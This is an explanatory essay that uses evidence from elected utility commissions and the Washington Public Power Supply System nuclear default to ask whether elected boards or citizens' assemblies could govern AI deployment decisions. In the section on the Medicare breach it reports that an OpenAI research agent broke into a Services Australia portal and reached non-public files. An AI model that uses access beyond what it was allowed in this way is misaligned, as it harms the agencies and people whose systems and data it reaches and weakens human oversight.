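# Elected boards and citizens' assemblies for AI deployment decisions: what energy governance shows about public input and technical knowledge

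## What are elected boards and citizens' assemblies, and which AI decisions could they take?

Elected boards and citizens' assemblies both give ordinary people a part in technical decisions, and both have been used in energy policy. Members of an elected board have the legal power to refuse a price rise or approve a power plant, and voters can remove them at the next election. Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot, serve for a limited time and usually only advise a government, which can ignore their advice. Energy policy is a good place to look for evidence on the newer question of whether either body could give people a voice over the most capable AI systems.

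The term "elected energy board" covers two kinds of body. An elected utility commission is a state regulator, chosen by voters, that sets the prices and approves the investments of privately owned utilities. In Arizona, for example, voters across the state elect five commissioners, who decide what the privately owned Arizona Public Service may charge for electricity. Such a commission works rather like a court. The company files a request with its evidence, other parties challenge it, and the commissioners vote. Consumer advocates and large industrial customers often take part as intervenors, which are parties other than the company that may bring evidence and question witnesses. An elected utility board governs a utility that the public or its customers own, so its members run the utility rather than regulate it. Residents of the Sacramento area, for example, elect the seven directors of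 their electric utility.

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to mirror the population. They hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Selection by lot is called sortition, and organizers usually balance the draw for age, sex, region, education and similar traits. In 2019 France convened an assembly of 150 people and asked them how the country could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way. In a deliberative poll, which is similar, organizers survey a random sample of people before and after they study and discuss a question, but the participants make no joint recommendation.

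### Energy democracy

The case for using such bodies in energy is often called energy democracy. The *Energy Democracy Roundtable Report* (2023) uses the term for the idea that energy policy should serve goals people set together, and that the public should have more control over the energy it depends on. In *Energy Democracy*, Burke and Stephens (2018) treat it as a social movement to resist the dominance of fossil fuels, reclaim energy systems and restructure them democratically. They matched 22 policy instruments against 26 outcomes the movement hopes for. Energy democracy includes elected oversight of utilities and policymaking by deliberating citizens, but also community ownership of solar panels, which involves no public body.

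Shelley Welton criticizes that breadth in *Grasping for Energy Democracy*, a *Michigan Law Review* article, arguing that people who debate energy law use "energy democracy" in different and often conflicting senses. The ambiguity matters in practice because a vote for a commissioner and a seat in an assembly give power to different people. In a separate review, Burke and Stephens also noted that there was little empirical research on particular initiatives when the idea became popular.

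Welton also observes that many current energy questions, such as how much to rely on new nuclear plants or how to reward owners of rooftop solar while keeping power affordable for everyone else, are less technical and more about values than most of what energy officials used to decide. Few questions in energy or AI are purely technical or purely about values. How likely a new AI model is to help a novice make a biological weapon is a technical question, but how much of that risk to accept in return for faster medical research is a question of values, and expertise in machine learning gives nobody special authority over it.

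### Four AI decisions and who takes them

A deployment decision settles whether to release or use an AI model, who gets access, and what safeguards apply. The best-known case is the release of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the United States the developer decides, and the federal government takes part by agreement. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order of June 2 then provided for a voluntary framework for dealings between developers and the government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The public could not comment, and Forlini (2026)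 reported in August, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

On September 29, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the result as industry self-regulation. Companies also decide for themselves whether to hold a model back. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic has voluntarily paused model launches. These decisions affect everyone a model can reach or harm, but those people have no vote, and most of them live outside the United States.

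A developer also makes ongoing decisions about safeguards and access: what its model will refuse to do, who may use a version with fewer restrictions, and what protections apply to models that only its own staff use. California and New York already require developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. These laws let outsiders read about the decisions but still leave them to the developer. Customers accept terms of service and can switch to another provider, but the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack never agreed to any terms.

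Officials decide whether and how a government uses AI in a public service. On the morning of the accord, Trump also unveiled America.gov, which Basu describes as an AI-powered front door to federal services. Citizens can in principle use their vote to punish a president for a bad system, but they must use the same vote to judge everything else the president has done. Residents without citizenship and people under 18 may depend on the service just as much, but they cannot vote in presidential elections.

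Elected energy boards already make one kind of AI decision, which concerns the power supply for data centers rather than the models that run in them. In the United States, a city or county usually controls the use of the land. The local utility supplies the power, and if it is privately owned, a state commission approves its prices and major investments. Voters elect that commission in about ten states, and governors appoint most members elsewhere. A household can share the cost of new power lines without having a vote in the county that approved the data center. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill dated March 25, would halt new data centers until Congress passes protections against the dangers of AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) includes the condition that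 people must have the power to approve or reject AI data centers in their own communities.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia in June 2026 is an example of the public having no say in how AI is deployed. OpenAI had set an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files.

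Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The breach took place on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10, twelve weeks after the breach, the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure.

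The damage seems to have been small. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Albanese did not believe at that stage that the agent had obtained personal information, and OpenAI told Services Australia that its own review had found no sign of access to patient records. Still, a board or assembly that voted only on releases would never have considered this agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. An elected American commission would also have given Australians no vote, though an assembly could in principle draw members from several countries.

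Australia didn't lack technical knowledge, either. The agency's security staff confirmed the weakness within days of getting the email. For the twelve weeks before that, they didn't know anything had happened, and a body full of engineers would have been equally unaware. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but the scope of the duty is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the EU's AI Office.

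### Two proposals to move the decision

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an outline for legislation on November 30, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and bases the outline on five principles.

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
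- Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test frontier models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, would have to pass before a much stronger model could help to improve later ones.
- A qualified agency would block models that cross set thresholds of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

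Under this plan, government could stop both commercial releases and training runs inside companies. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on the essay, calls this combination "something close to a license to train." It contrasts the plan with an essay that OpenAI's leaders published the same day, which proposes shared limits on AI capability but does not give government a role. Amodei's plan is modeled on a technical regulator. In an earlier essay, from June 2026, he compared frontier models to airplanes and pointed to the Federal Aviation Administration, whose head the president appoints.

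These measures would give the public information through the disclosure of incidents. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei insists that compliance with the new law should not shield a company from lawsuits, which would leave the public a remedy, and that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. A state could then try an elected AI commission, although Amodei does not suggest one there. Amodei also wants a decision to block a model to follow "a well-defined administrative process". This could leave room for public input too, because utility regulation is such a process and lets intervenors question the company in front of the people who will decide.

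Expertise may not be enough to settle these decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power to block models but thinks the current science of risk assessment makes contested judgment calls unavoidable. If that is right, experts in an agency would also be relying on judgment, which weakens the case for leaving the decisions to them alone, though lay people would not necessarily judge better. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a different worry about Amodei's earlier essay of September, which was that the person proposing how to govern the race runs the company that is winning it.

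Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to go much further. Sanders' office announced their bill on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the bill has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

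An advisory board of AI experts would give the agency independent scientific and technical advice. The summary includes no seat for the public. Sanders's data center bill would let local people approve or reject the buildings. Giving local people a say over construction and experts a say over models makes sense if lay people can't judge the models.

### Three gaps in knowledge, and capture

People make the same argument against elected energy boards, saying that the boards fail because their members lack technical knowledge. Technical knowledge here means understanding a technology, its costs and its risks well enough to test an expert's claim about it. The argument is plausible, but it could be about any of three different groups.

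Voters may be unable to tell a good commissioner from a bad one. When an electricity bill goes up, the cause could be the price of gas or a poor investment that regulators approved ten years earlier, and the bill looks much the same either way. Board members have to rule on a company's plans using evidence that the company largely prepared, though they have years in office to learn and may have staff to help them. Members of an assembly may start with no knowledge of the subject and have only a few weekends to learn. They also depend heavily on whoever picks the speakers and writes the briefing papers. A remedy for one group's lack of knowledge may not help another group. An engineering course for board members, for instance, would not help voters judge which members had used it well.

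Capture is a rival explanation for the same failures. A public body is captured when it comes to serve the industry or group it is meant to oversee, because of campaign money, the prospect of a later job or long familiarity. A captured commissioner may understand that a project is bad and approve it anyway, and from outside, that vote looks the same as one from a commissioner who didn't understand the project. Comparing the decisions of trained members, or members with independent staff, with those of the rest can help tell the two explanations apart. If the decisions don't differ, ignorance was probably not the main problem.

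The two can also reinforce each other, since a member who can't test a claim has to rely on someone who can, often the company making it. This is a serious problem for frontier AI because outsiders can examine an unreleased model only as far as the company that built it allows.

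## Do elected energy regulators serve the public better than appointed ones?

Households in states with elected utility commissions have probably paid somewhat less for electricity than households elsewhere, though the elections may not be the reason. Economists have argued about this for more than forty years. Nearly all of their evidence is about prices, so it matters how commissions set prices and who supplies the figures they use.

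### How a rate case works

A privately owned utility usually has no competitor in its area. In exchange for that monopoly it needs a state commission's approval for its prices, as the American Economic Liberties Project (2025) explains in a guide to rate cases. The commission first works out how much revenue the company needs in a year:

Revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

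The rate base is what the company has invested in power plants, wires and other property, less the depreciation that customers have already paid. The allowed return covers the interest on the company's debt and a profit for its shareholders, called the return on equity. Suppose a utility has a rate base of $10 billion and finances half of it with debt at 5% and half with shareholders' money at 9.5%. Customers pay $250 million a year in interest and $475 million in profit. One percentage point of return on the $5 billion of equity is worth $50 million a year, not counting the income tax on it, which customers also pay. If shareholders financed 55.5% instead of half, customers would pay about $25 million more a year at the same rates, because equity costs more than debt.

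A utility makes no profit on operating costs because customers only repay them. Its profit grows with the rate base, so if its allowed return is higher than investors demand, it has a reason to build more than it needs.

In 2025 Tucson Electric Power (TEP) asked the Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's elected utility regulator, for a 13% rate increase. *TEP rate case* (Kunichoff, 2026) reported that the company also wanted to update its rates every year under a formula instead of waiting several years between cases. A utility opens a rate case by filing a request like this with supporting evidence. TEP's evidence covered costs up to the end of 2024.

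The other parties then ask the company for documents and data, a stage called discovery. One of them was the Residential Utility Consumer Office (RUCO), a state agency that represents household customers in these cases, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *RUCO v. ACC* (2015). RUCO complained that TEP had handed over only 25 invoices to support more than $1 million in meal costs. TEP answered that it had offered to show RUCO the rest in person, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Regulators approve TEP rate increase and yearly rate reviews* (2026). Meanwhile, the commission's staff analyze the request and intervenors prepare their case. In TEP's case, the staff's expert recommended a return on equity of at least 9.5%. Pima County, the City of Tucson and the state attorney general raised concerns about the size of the increase.

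At the hearing, witnesses testified under oath and the parties questioned them. Julia Matter, an administrative law judge employed by the commission, then wrote a 278-page recommended order supporting the yearly updates and an increase that would add 11.2% to the average household bill.

Commissioners can amend the judge's draft before voting on it. Arizona's five commissioners did so on November 17, 2026, in more than a dozen votes over eight hours. The judge had removed half of the disputed spending on meals, entertainment and gifts, and the commissioners removed all of it. They then approved the increase 4 to 1, with two of the yes votes coming from commissioners who had already lost their seats. TEP had not yet filed estimates of how the amendments would affect bills.

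The commissioners' freedom is limited because they have to rule on the evidence in the record. Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson wanted to shorten the period when TEP charges its highest evening price, but the record could support only a trial program, not new rates, so she settled for that.

The votes on profit were harder for an outsider to follow. The judge had recommended a return on equity of 9.65%. Vice Chair Rachel Walden proposed 9.4%, arguing that yearly updates make TEP's business less risky. The staff objected that this was below anything their expert had recommended, but Walden won 3 to 2. Chair Nick Myers then won another 3–2 vote to add a return on the "fair value increment", roughly the amount by which TEP's property is worth more than it cost. Only Commissioner René Lopez supported both changes. TEP's lawyer calculated that together they came to about 9.67%, slightly above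 the judge's recommendation. Voters who heard only about Walden's amendment would have thought the commission had cut the company's profit.

In a 2024 case, the commission adopted its judge's figure. Arizona Public Service had asked for 10.25% and got 9.55%, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC votes on Arizona Public Service Company rate case* (2024).

A party that loses before a commission can appeal to a court. Guerriero (2009), in *Accountability in Government and Regulatory Policies*, cites figures showing that parties appealed about 37% of American commissions' decisions between 1974 and 1979, and that courts partly reversed about 44% of the cases. More recently, the Arizona Court of Appeals threw out a charge on customers with rooftop solar panels, according to an opinion article in the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The commission's judge had allowed testimony that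 opponents couldn't properly cross-examine, and had made customers prove that the charge should be removed.

Some numbers in the formula are easy to check, since tax rates are public and the interest on old bonds is fixed. But the company knows far better than anyone else which repairs could have waited, whether a cheaper design would have worked, and what it costs to serve a new data center. Discovery narrows this gap only if someone knows what to ask for. Not even the company can observe the return that investors require, so the parties' experts estimate it and disagree.

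### Why a separate election might matter

Appointed commissioners answer to politicians who also face voters, so electing the commissioners wouldn't obviously change anything. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley, 2002), a review of the research, notes that some economists have modeled the two systems this way, and that in their models both kinds of commission end up doing what the median voter wants.

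Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, argue that appointed regulators are more likely to favor the utility, because a vote for governor covers many issues at once. For example, 95 of every 100 voters in a state might choose a governor based on taxes and schools, while the other five own utility shares or work for the utility and vote to protect that interest. All 95 would like cheaper power, but none would change their vote over it. Both parties can then compete for the five by promising a commissioner who is friendly to the company, without losing any of the 95. This form of capture comes from the ballot itself and doesn't require a corrupt governor. Campaign contributions from the industry push in the same direction.

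With a separate election for commissioner, the 95 vote on electricity alone, and a candidate who sides with the company loses. This conclusion assumes that voters know something about the candidates and that the contest is about regulation. In Arizona, commission candidates run in party primaries, so a voter who knows only a candidate's party may still choose partly on taxes and schools.

Guerriero makes the same prediction for a different reason. In the model, a utility's costs are either high or low, and only the company knows which. A low-cost company can profit by pretending its costs are high. The regulator may find evidence of the true costs, and is more likely to find it with more effort and talent. If effort wins enough votes, elected regulators work harder to find this evidence than appointed ones, who care more about their professional reputation. Prices then fall because elected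 regulators find out more, even if they are no more sympathetic to consumers.

The difference between the two explanations matters for AI. If Guerriero is right, elections make officials better at testing a company's claims, but if Besley and Coate are right, elections change whose interests officials favor, and officials may understand the company no better than before. Both theories predict lower prices, so lower prices don't show which one is correct.

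### The price comparisons

Early studies mostly found no difference between elected and appointed regulators. Kenneth Costello reviewed them in 1984 and concluded that the method of selection "probably makes little difference to the average ratepayer" (quoted by Besley). Many of these studies compared states within a single year, when a drought or a costly new plant can easily hide a modest effect.

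Besley and Coate used a longer record, comparing long-run average prices for residential, commercial and industrial customers in 40 states that kept the same system from 1960 to 1997. They controlled for nationwide yearly changes, an index of each state's costs, and demographic and economic differences. Residential prices were significantly lower in states that elected their commissioners, by about $60 per household per year in 1992 dollars. Besley's review gives no comparable saving for commercial or industrial customers, which fits the theory fairly well, since households have most of the votes. Elected commissions were also less likely to pass changes in cost on to customers.

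Besley argues that the long record eases the worry that states with elected regulators simply differ from the others, but it does so only in part. No state in the sample changed its system, so Besley and Coate were still comparing different states. Nearly four decades of data average out droughts, but a permanent advantage such as cheap hydropower still affects the comparison unless the cost index captures it. The finding about passing on costs is somewhat stronger because it concerns how prices change within a state, which a permanently low price wouldn't explain.

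*Does Private Ownership Reduce Political Distortions* (Boylan, 2018) offers a partial check, using average prices at 339 private and 691 city-owned utilities from 1990 to 2014. Private utilities charged roughly 8% more under appointed commissions, with similar gaps for households and businesses, though Boylan doesn't discuss this result. Hydropower can't explain the gap, because the study compares each utility with itself over time. But this method also means that the estimate can come only from utilities whose commission changed, at least in part, from elected to appointed or back. Few commissions changed, and anything else that happened in those states around the same time could explain the gap.

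Other work points mostly the same way. *Do elections prevent regulatory capture*, a University of Missouri paper on electricity and natural gas, reports some benefit for industrial as well as residential customers. A researcher writing in Utility Dive found that after Congress repealed a law on utility holding companies, affected utilities won higher returns on equity where legislatures appoint the commissioners than where voters elect them. But that comparison doesn't cover commissioners appointed by governors, who are the majority.

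In *The selection of public utility commissioners*, Boyes and McDowell (1989) argued that what counts is how close a commission is to the people it serves, whether or not they elect it. If so, earlier researchers who compared elected and appointed commissions may have been asking the wrong question. In a large sample of utilities from 1981 to 1983, utility rates were lower where the group of consumers who vote was more narrowly defined. Interest rates were unusually high in those years, so the result may not hold when they are lower. If it does, an appointed body with a small and well-defined public could serve that public better than an elected body that answers to a whole state.

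### Election years, parties and complaints

Boylan found signs that prices fall around elections under appointed commissions, although critics expect elected regulators to be the ones who hold prices down before an election and raise them afterwards. Private utilities charged about 0.7% less in years when their state elected a governor, and city-owned utilities charged about 0.5% less in years when their city elected a mayor. Both estimates are small and only weakly significant. In the year of a governor's election and the year before it, private utilities' prices were 0.7% lower under appointed commissions and 0.3% lower under elected ones, but the difference is not statistically significant. Private utilities in states with elected commissions made up only about 3% of the data, so the estimate for them is very rough. In older data, from 1964 to 1979, prices dipped by around 1% before governors'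 elections, but only in states with appointed commissions.

This comparison may make elected commissioners look better than they are, because a commissioner can face the voters in a year when the governor doesn't. Still, appointing regulators doesn't seem to stop elections from affecting electricity prices. The dip in prices was deepest in the states that statehouse reporters had rated most corrupt, and Boylan's estimates imply a fall of about 2.5% in Rhode Island, which had the worst rating. Appointed commissioners also have their own jobs to think about. Hauge, Jamison and Prieger found in *Oust the Louse* that higher electricity prices made commissioners more likely to lose their posts, counting both lost elections and failures to win reappointment.

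Boylan's explanation for the gap between private and city-owned utilities resembles the argument about closeness. States regulate the private companies, and a state's voters are more varied than a city's and know less about their officials, so they are easier to win over with a well-timed low price. City-owned utilities, however, reacted more slowly to costs. When the cost of energy fell by one cent per kilowatt-hour, the chance of a residential price cut rose by 8 percentage points at private utilities and by 5 at city-owned ones. Boylan notes that small size or poor management could explain this as well as politics.

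Commissioners' party matters under both systems, but for different decisions. Quast (2006), in *Do Elected Public Utility Commissioners Behave More Politically than Appointed Ones*, studied telephone prices, which the same commissions often regulated. Party had a significant effect on what elected commissions let companies charge rivals for using their networks, but little effect on the network prices set by appointed commissions. For the retail prices that households paid, party made a difference only among appointed commissioners. One possible reason is that voters see their own phone bill and punish a high one whatever the party, while hardly anyone follows the price of leasing a network, so elected commissioners are free to follow their party when setting it. If that is right, a separate election disciplines officials mainly on decisions voters can see.

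Arizona is the only state where researchers have closely studied what influences elected commissioners. Parinandi and Hitt (2018), in *How Politics Influences the Energy Pricing Decisions of Elected Public Utilities Commissioners*, combined data on the commission's rate decisions with interviews. Commissioners set prices more favorable to consumers when inflation rose and when citizens complained more. Parinandi and Hitt did not find that lobbying by industry or interest groups influenced the rates.

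The finding on lobbying counts against a simple story of regulatory capture, though it comes from a single state and lobbying is only one route to influence, alongside campaign money. The finding on complaints is harder to interpret. A commissioner can learn from a complaint that a bill is hard to pay, but not whether the underlying cost was necessary. Inflation raises a utility's own costs too, so a commission that holds prices down when inflation is high may be protecting families from paying for waste or delaying a bill they will have to pay later. Parinandi and Hitt leave open how much of this is pandering.

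### Which states elect, and who pays later

States were not randomly assigned to elect or appoint their regulators. According to Besley, fourteen states elected their commissioners in 1960 and eleven did in 1997, and only six states changed their method in between. Ten states now elect them, according to Canary Media's *Voters in 9 states will pick the people overseeing their power bills* (2026).

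Guerriero studied why states choose to elect or appoint regulators, using data on 49 states from 1970 to 1997. States were more likely to adopt elections when cheaper ways of generating power were available, and less likely when Republicans made the reform. The first finding makes it harder to credit elections with low prices, because cheap power may have led states to adopt elections. Guerriero tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect a state's choice of system but have no other effect on its prices. After the correction, elected regulators were still associated with lower prices. However, such factors are hard to find, and the correction is reliable only to the extent that the ones used meet these conditions.

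Some consumers who can't vote for their regulator may instead organize and argue their case before it. Besley cites the political scientist William Gormley's observation that consumer movements were much more active in states with appointed commissions. Such activism would make elected and appointed systems look more alike than they are, and it suggests that a strong intervenor can give consumers some of the influence an election would.

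Alabama elects its commission and has high energy bills. Supporters of legislation to end the elections argued that appointing commissioners could lower those bills. Experts told News From The States that the evidence for this was at best mixed and that other factors drive rates.

Low prices can also be a sign that regulators are underpaying investors. Once a utility has built a power plant, it can't move it. A commission could then set prices that cover fuel and wages but not the original investment, and the plant would keep running. Investors can foresee this, so they demand higher returns or don't invest. Besley recounts that early gas companies wanted state commissions to replace city regulators for this reason, since they thought state officials would be more sympathetic to producers. Regulators' closeness to consumers, which Boyes and McDowell linked to lower rates, may therefore also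 make investment more expensive or discourage it.

Investors seem to regard elected commissions as a risk. Besley reports that John Formby and colleagues, who studied privately owned utilities between 1979 and 1983, found lower bond ratings in states with elected commissions. S&P Global also sees greater risk for investors in those states, because a candidate who seems open to rate increases is unlikely to be popular. A lower rating usually means higher interest, which customers pay under the rate formula. On $5 billion of debt, an extra quarter of a percentage point would cost them $12.5 million a year. Besley and Coate measured savings in final prices, which should already include the extra interest but can't include the harm to customers when a power line isn't built.

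There is some evidence that lower investment under elected commissions makes power less reliable. Besley and Coate counted power interruptions from 1984 to 1997 and found more of them in states with elected commissions. Besley calls this only suggestive, and weather is an obvious alternative explanation, since several of those states are in the stormy South. Lower investment doesn't always hurt customers, because utilities have a reason to overbuild. One would have to examine the projects an elected commission refused to know whether it was right to refuse them.

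### Judging something new

Elected commissioners are more likely than appointed ones to come from politics and less likely to come from utility regulation. Yet most studies have found that prices in states that elect them are lower or no different, which suggests that a lack of technical knowledge is not enough to let companies fool a commission into approving higher prices. In ordinary rate cases, either the missing knowledge has cost customers little or a stronger motive to resist the company has made up for it. Staff, judges and intervenors also do much of the technical work before the commissioners vote.

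An ordinary rate case is an easy test, however. The company has run the same kind of equipment for decades, so a commission can judge what is reasonable from its past costs and those of its neighbors. A commission that rules on a new kind of reactor has much less to compare it with. Voters also learn the result late, because the full cost may not show up on their bills until years after the approval, when the commissioners who gave it have left office. None of the price studies tested whether elected commissioners were better or worse at telling a sound project from an unsound one.

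Besley and Coate's argument suggests that electing AI regulators separately would give candidates a reason to side with the public on AI, which competes with every other issue in a presidential vote. But the effect that economists have measured depends on a price that households see every month, set for people who live in the state and can vote there. Releasing a frontier model produces no such bill, and its worst effects may be rare and may fall on people in other countries. An elected AI commissioner could be entirely loyal to the voters and still know little about the model beyond what the developer, the staff and the newspapers said.

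## What went wrong when a board of elected officials built nuclear plants?

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of local public utilities, set out in the 1970s to build five nuclear plants but finished only one. It abandoned plants 4 and 5 in January 1982 and defaulted the next year on the $2.25 billion of bonds it had sold to pay for them. The staff of the federal securities regulator, the SEC (1988), called this the largest payment default in the history of municipal bonds. Most of the agency's directors were elected officials who had to judge a technology that was new to them. Their record therefore bears on whether elected officials can tell a sound project from an unsound one, a question the price studies left open.

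The Washington Public Power Supply System (1981) listed 23 members: 19 public utility districts and four cities. Each member named one director. An advisory panel to the governors of Washington and Oregon noted that most directors also sat on the elected governing body of the utility they represented (Preston, Ellis & Holman, 1983). Voters had chosen these people to run a local utility, but nobody directly elected the Supply System's board. The agency also had no retail customers who might have complained about a bill.

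Before the nuclear program, the board had built two projects, a small hydroelectric plant and a generating station that used steam from a federal reactor. Both worked, and together they cost about $135 million. Preston, Ellis & Holman put the original estimate for the five nuclear plants at about $6.67 billion, roughly fifty times as much.

### Circular forecasts

The program began because the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power from the Northwest's federal dams, expected demand to exceed what the dams could supply. In 1968 Bonneville and its customers announced plans for 20 nuclear plants and two coal-fired plants by 1990, according to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's power planning body.

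A regional committee produced the forecasts by adding up each utility's estimate of its future needs, checking only the arithmetic. Many small utilities had no forecaster, so Bonneville prepared their estimates. When the committee reported the total to Bonneville, part of what looked like the independent judgment of dozens of utilities was Bonneville's own.

Several errors pushed the total up. Some utilities assumed that customers would use just as much electricity when it cost more. The SEC found that if a company was considering sites in several districts for one factory, each district's utility could count the factory's demand. According to OlyWA Days of Change, a website of local recollections, Jim Lazar, a local economist and activist, noticed that every district had allowed for all the new industry it hoped to attract, which added up to more than the region could ever have attracted.

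In 1974 the committee forecast that its main area would use 18,257 average megawatts in 1980–81, but the area used 14,830. (An average megawatt is one megawatt supplied continuously for the whole period.) The error of 3,427 was about twice the expected output of plants 4 and 5 combined. Even the forecast made in 1980 was almost 10% too high for 1980–81. These figures come from the SEC's comparison of forecasts with actual use. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council gives smaller errors, of 600 to 1,600 megawatts a year.

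### Contracts to pay for plants that might never run

Bonneville carried the risk for plants 1 and 2 and most of plant 3. A utility signed up for a share of a plant and assigned that share to Bonneville, which deducted the cost of the share from the utility's power bill. If a utility owed Bonneville $100,000 for a month's power and its share of the plant cost $50,000 that month, it would pay $50,000 to Bonneville and $50,000 to the Supply System. Bonneville recovered the deducted amount through the rates it charged all its customers, and had to do so even if the plant never ran.

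New federal tax rules prevented this arrangement for later plants, so 88 utilities took on nearly all the risk of plants 4 and 5. They signed take-or-pay contracts, which obliged them to pay their share of the cost, however high, whether or not the plants produced any power. Preston, Ellis & Holman point out that public utilities across the country used such contracts, including for successful projects. But the contracts gave lenders less reason to examine the plants. Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which rate the safety of bonds, relied largely on the utilities' promise to pay and on the forecast need for power. Both agencies kept their ratings unchanged through four years of bond sales while the plants' estimated cost more than doubled.

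Only 19 of the 88 utilities belonged to the Supply System, so most of the utilities that would pay had no director on its board. A committee represented all 88, but the SEC found that it took little part in substantive decisions in the early years.

The contracts also kept the cost off household bills. The utilities owed nothing until the plants ran or until 1988, whichever came first, unless the Supply System canceled the plants. In 1981 plants 4 and 5 had still not affected customers' rates, so voters had no rate increase from those plants to punish officials for.

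### Borrowing to pay interest

The Supply System paid for plants 4 and 5 entirely with bonds, and it sold new bonds to pay the interest on the old ones, so its debt compounded. An agency that borrows $1 billion at 7% and keeps borrowing to cover the interest owes almost $2 billion after ten years, or $3.1 billion at 12%. The Supply System paid 5.93% interest on the first bonds for plants 4 and 5, sold in February 1977, and 12.44% on some of those it sold in December 1980. By the last sale, in March 1981, 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed went to interest, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council.

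Delays were therefore very expensive, and the way the Supply System built its plants caused many of them. Contractors started construction while engineers were still working on the design. This saves time if the design stays the same, but design changes repeatedly forced workers to stop and alter what they had already built.

Fourteen bond sales raised $2.25 billion, the original cost estimate for both plants. At the time of the last sale, plant 4 was 16% complete and plant 5 was 11%. The amount left to borrow rose from $3.2 billion after the first sale to $8.9 billion by May 1981.

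### "Tight but attainable" budgets

The estimated cost of plants 4 and 5 rose more than fivefold in six years:

| Date of estimate | Plants 4 and 5 together |
|---|---|
| January 1975 | $2.2 billion |
| January 1977 | $3.6 billion |
| January 1978 | $3.9 billion |
| January 1979 | $4.7 billion |
| July 1979 | $5.3 billion |
| July 1980 | $7.6 billion |
| November 1980 (not disclosed) | $9.9 billion |
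| May 1981 | $11.8 billion |

The SEC took these figures from the Supply System's internal papers. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council gives a lower final total of about $9.8 billion.

Managers deliberately kept the budgets low, or "tight but attainable", because they believed a larger budget would become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A tight target can be a sensible way to put pressure on contractors, but investors and utilities took the same number as a forecast of the cost. In the first risk analysis, in December 1977, consultants thought a target should have a 20% chance of being met, but a budget used to raise money should have an 80% chance.

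Bonneville had asked for that analysis because it needed realistic costs to set its own rates. The consultants put the chance of finishing plant 2 within its budget at 3% to 7%. In January 1978 they put the chance of finishing on schedule at 20% for plant 1, zero for plant 2 and 6% for plant 3. They didn't assess plants 4 and 5, but those were duplicates of plants 1 and 3, and the Supply System budgeted for them in the same way. It kept selling bonds for them for another three years.

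In 1979 Bonneville persuaded the Supply System to adopt budgets that had an even chance of being enough. The Supply System did this only once. In mid-1980 managers set new budgets that had about a 20% chance of being enough, although they knew that an even chance would have required another $1.5 billion across the five plants.

### The collapse and the default

In May 1981 the managing director recommended halting construction of plants 4 and 5. The banks that sold the bonds would keep selling them only if the 88 utilities began paying half the interest, and too few of the utilities agreed. The Supply System formally ended both projects on January 22, 1982.

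On June 15, 1983, the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's cities and public utility districts had lacked the authority to sign the contracts. State law allowed them to buy electricity or own a power plant, but they had promised to pay for someone else's plant even if it never produced any electricity. These utilities were responsible for more than 68% of the Supply System's share of the cost, and later rulings released the others.

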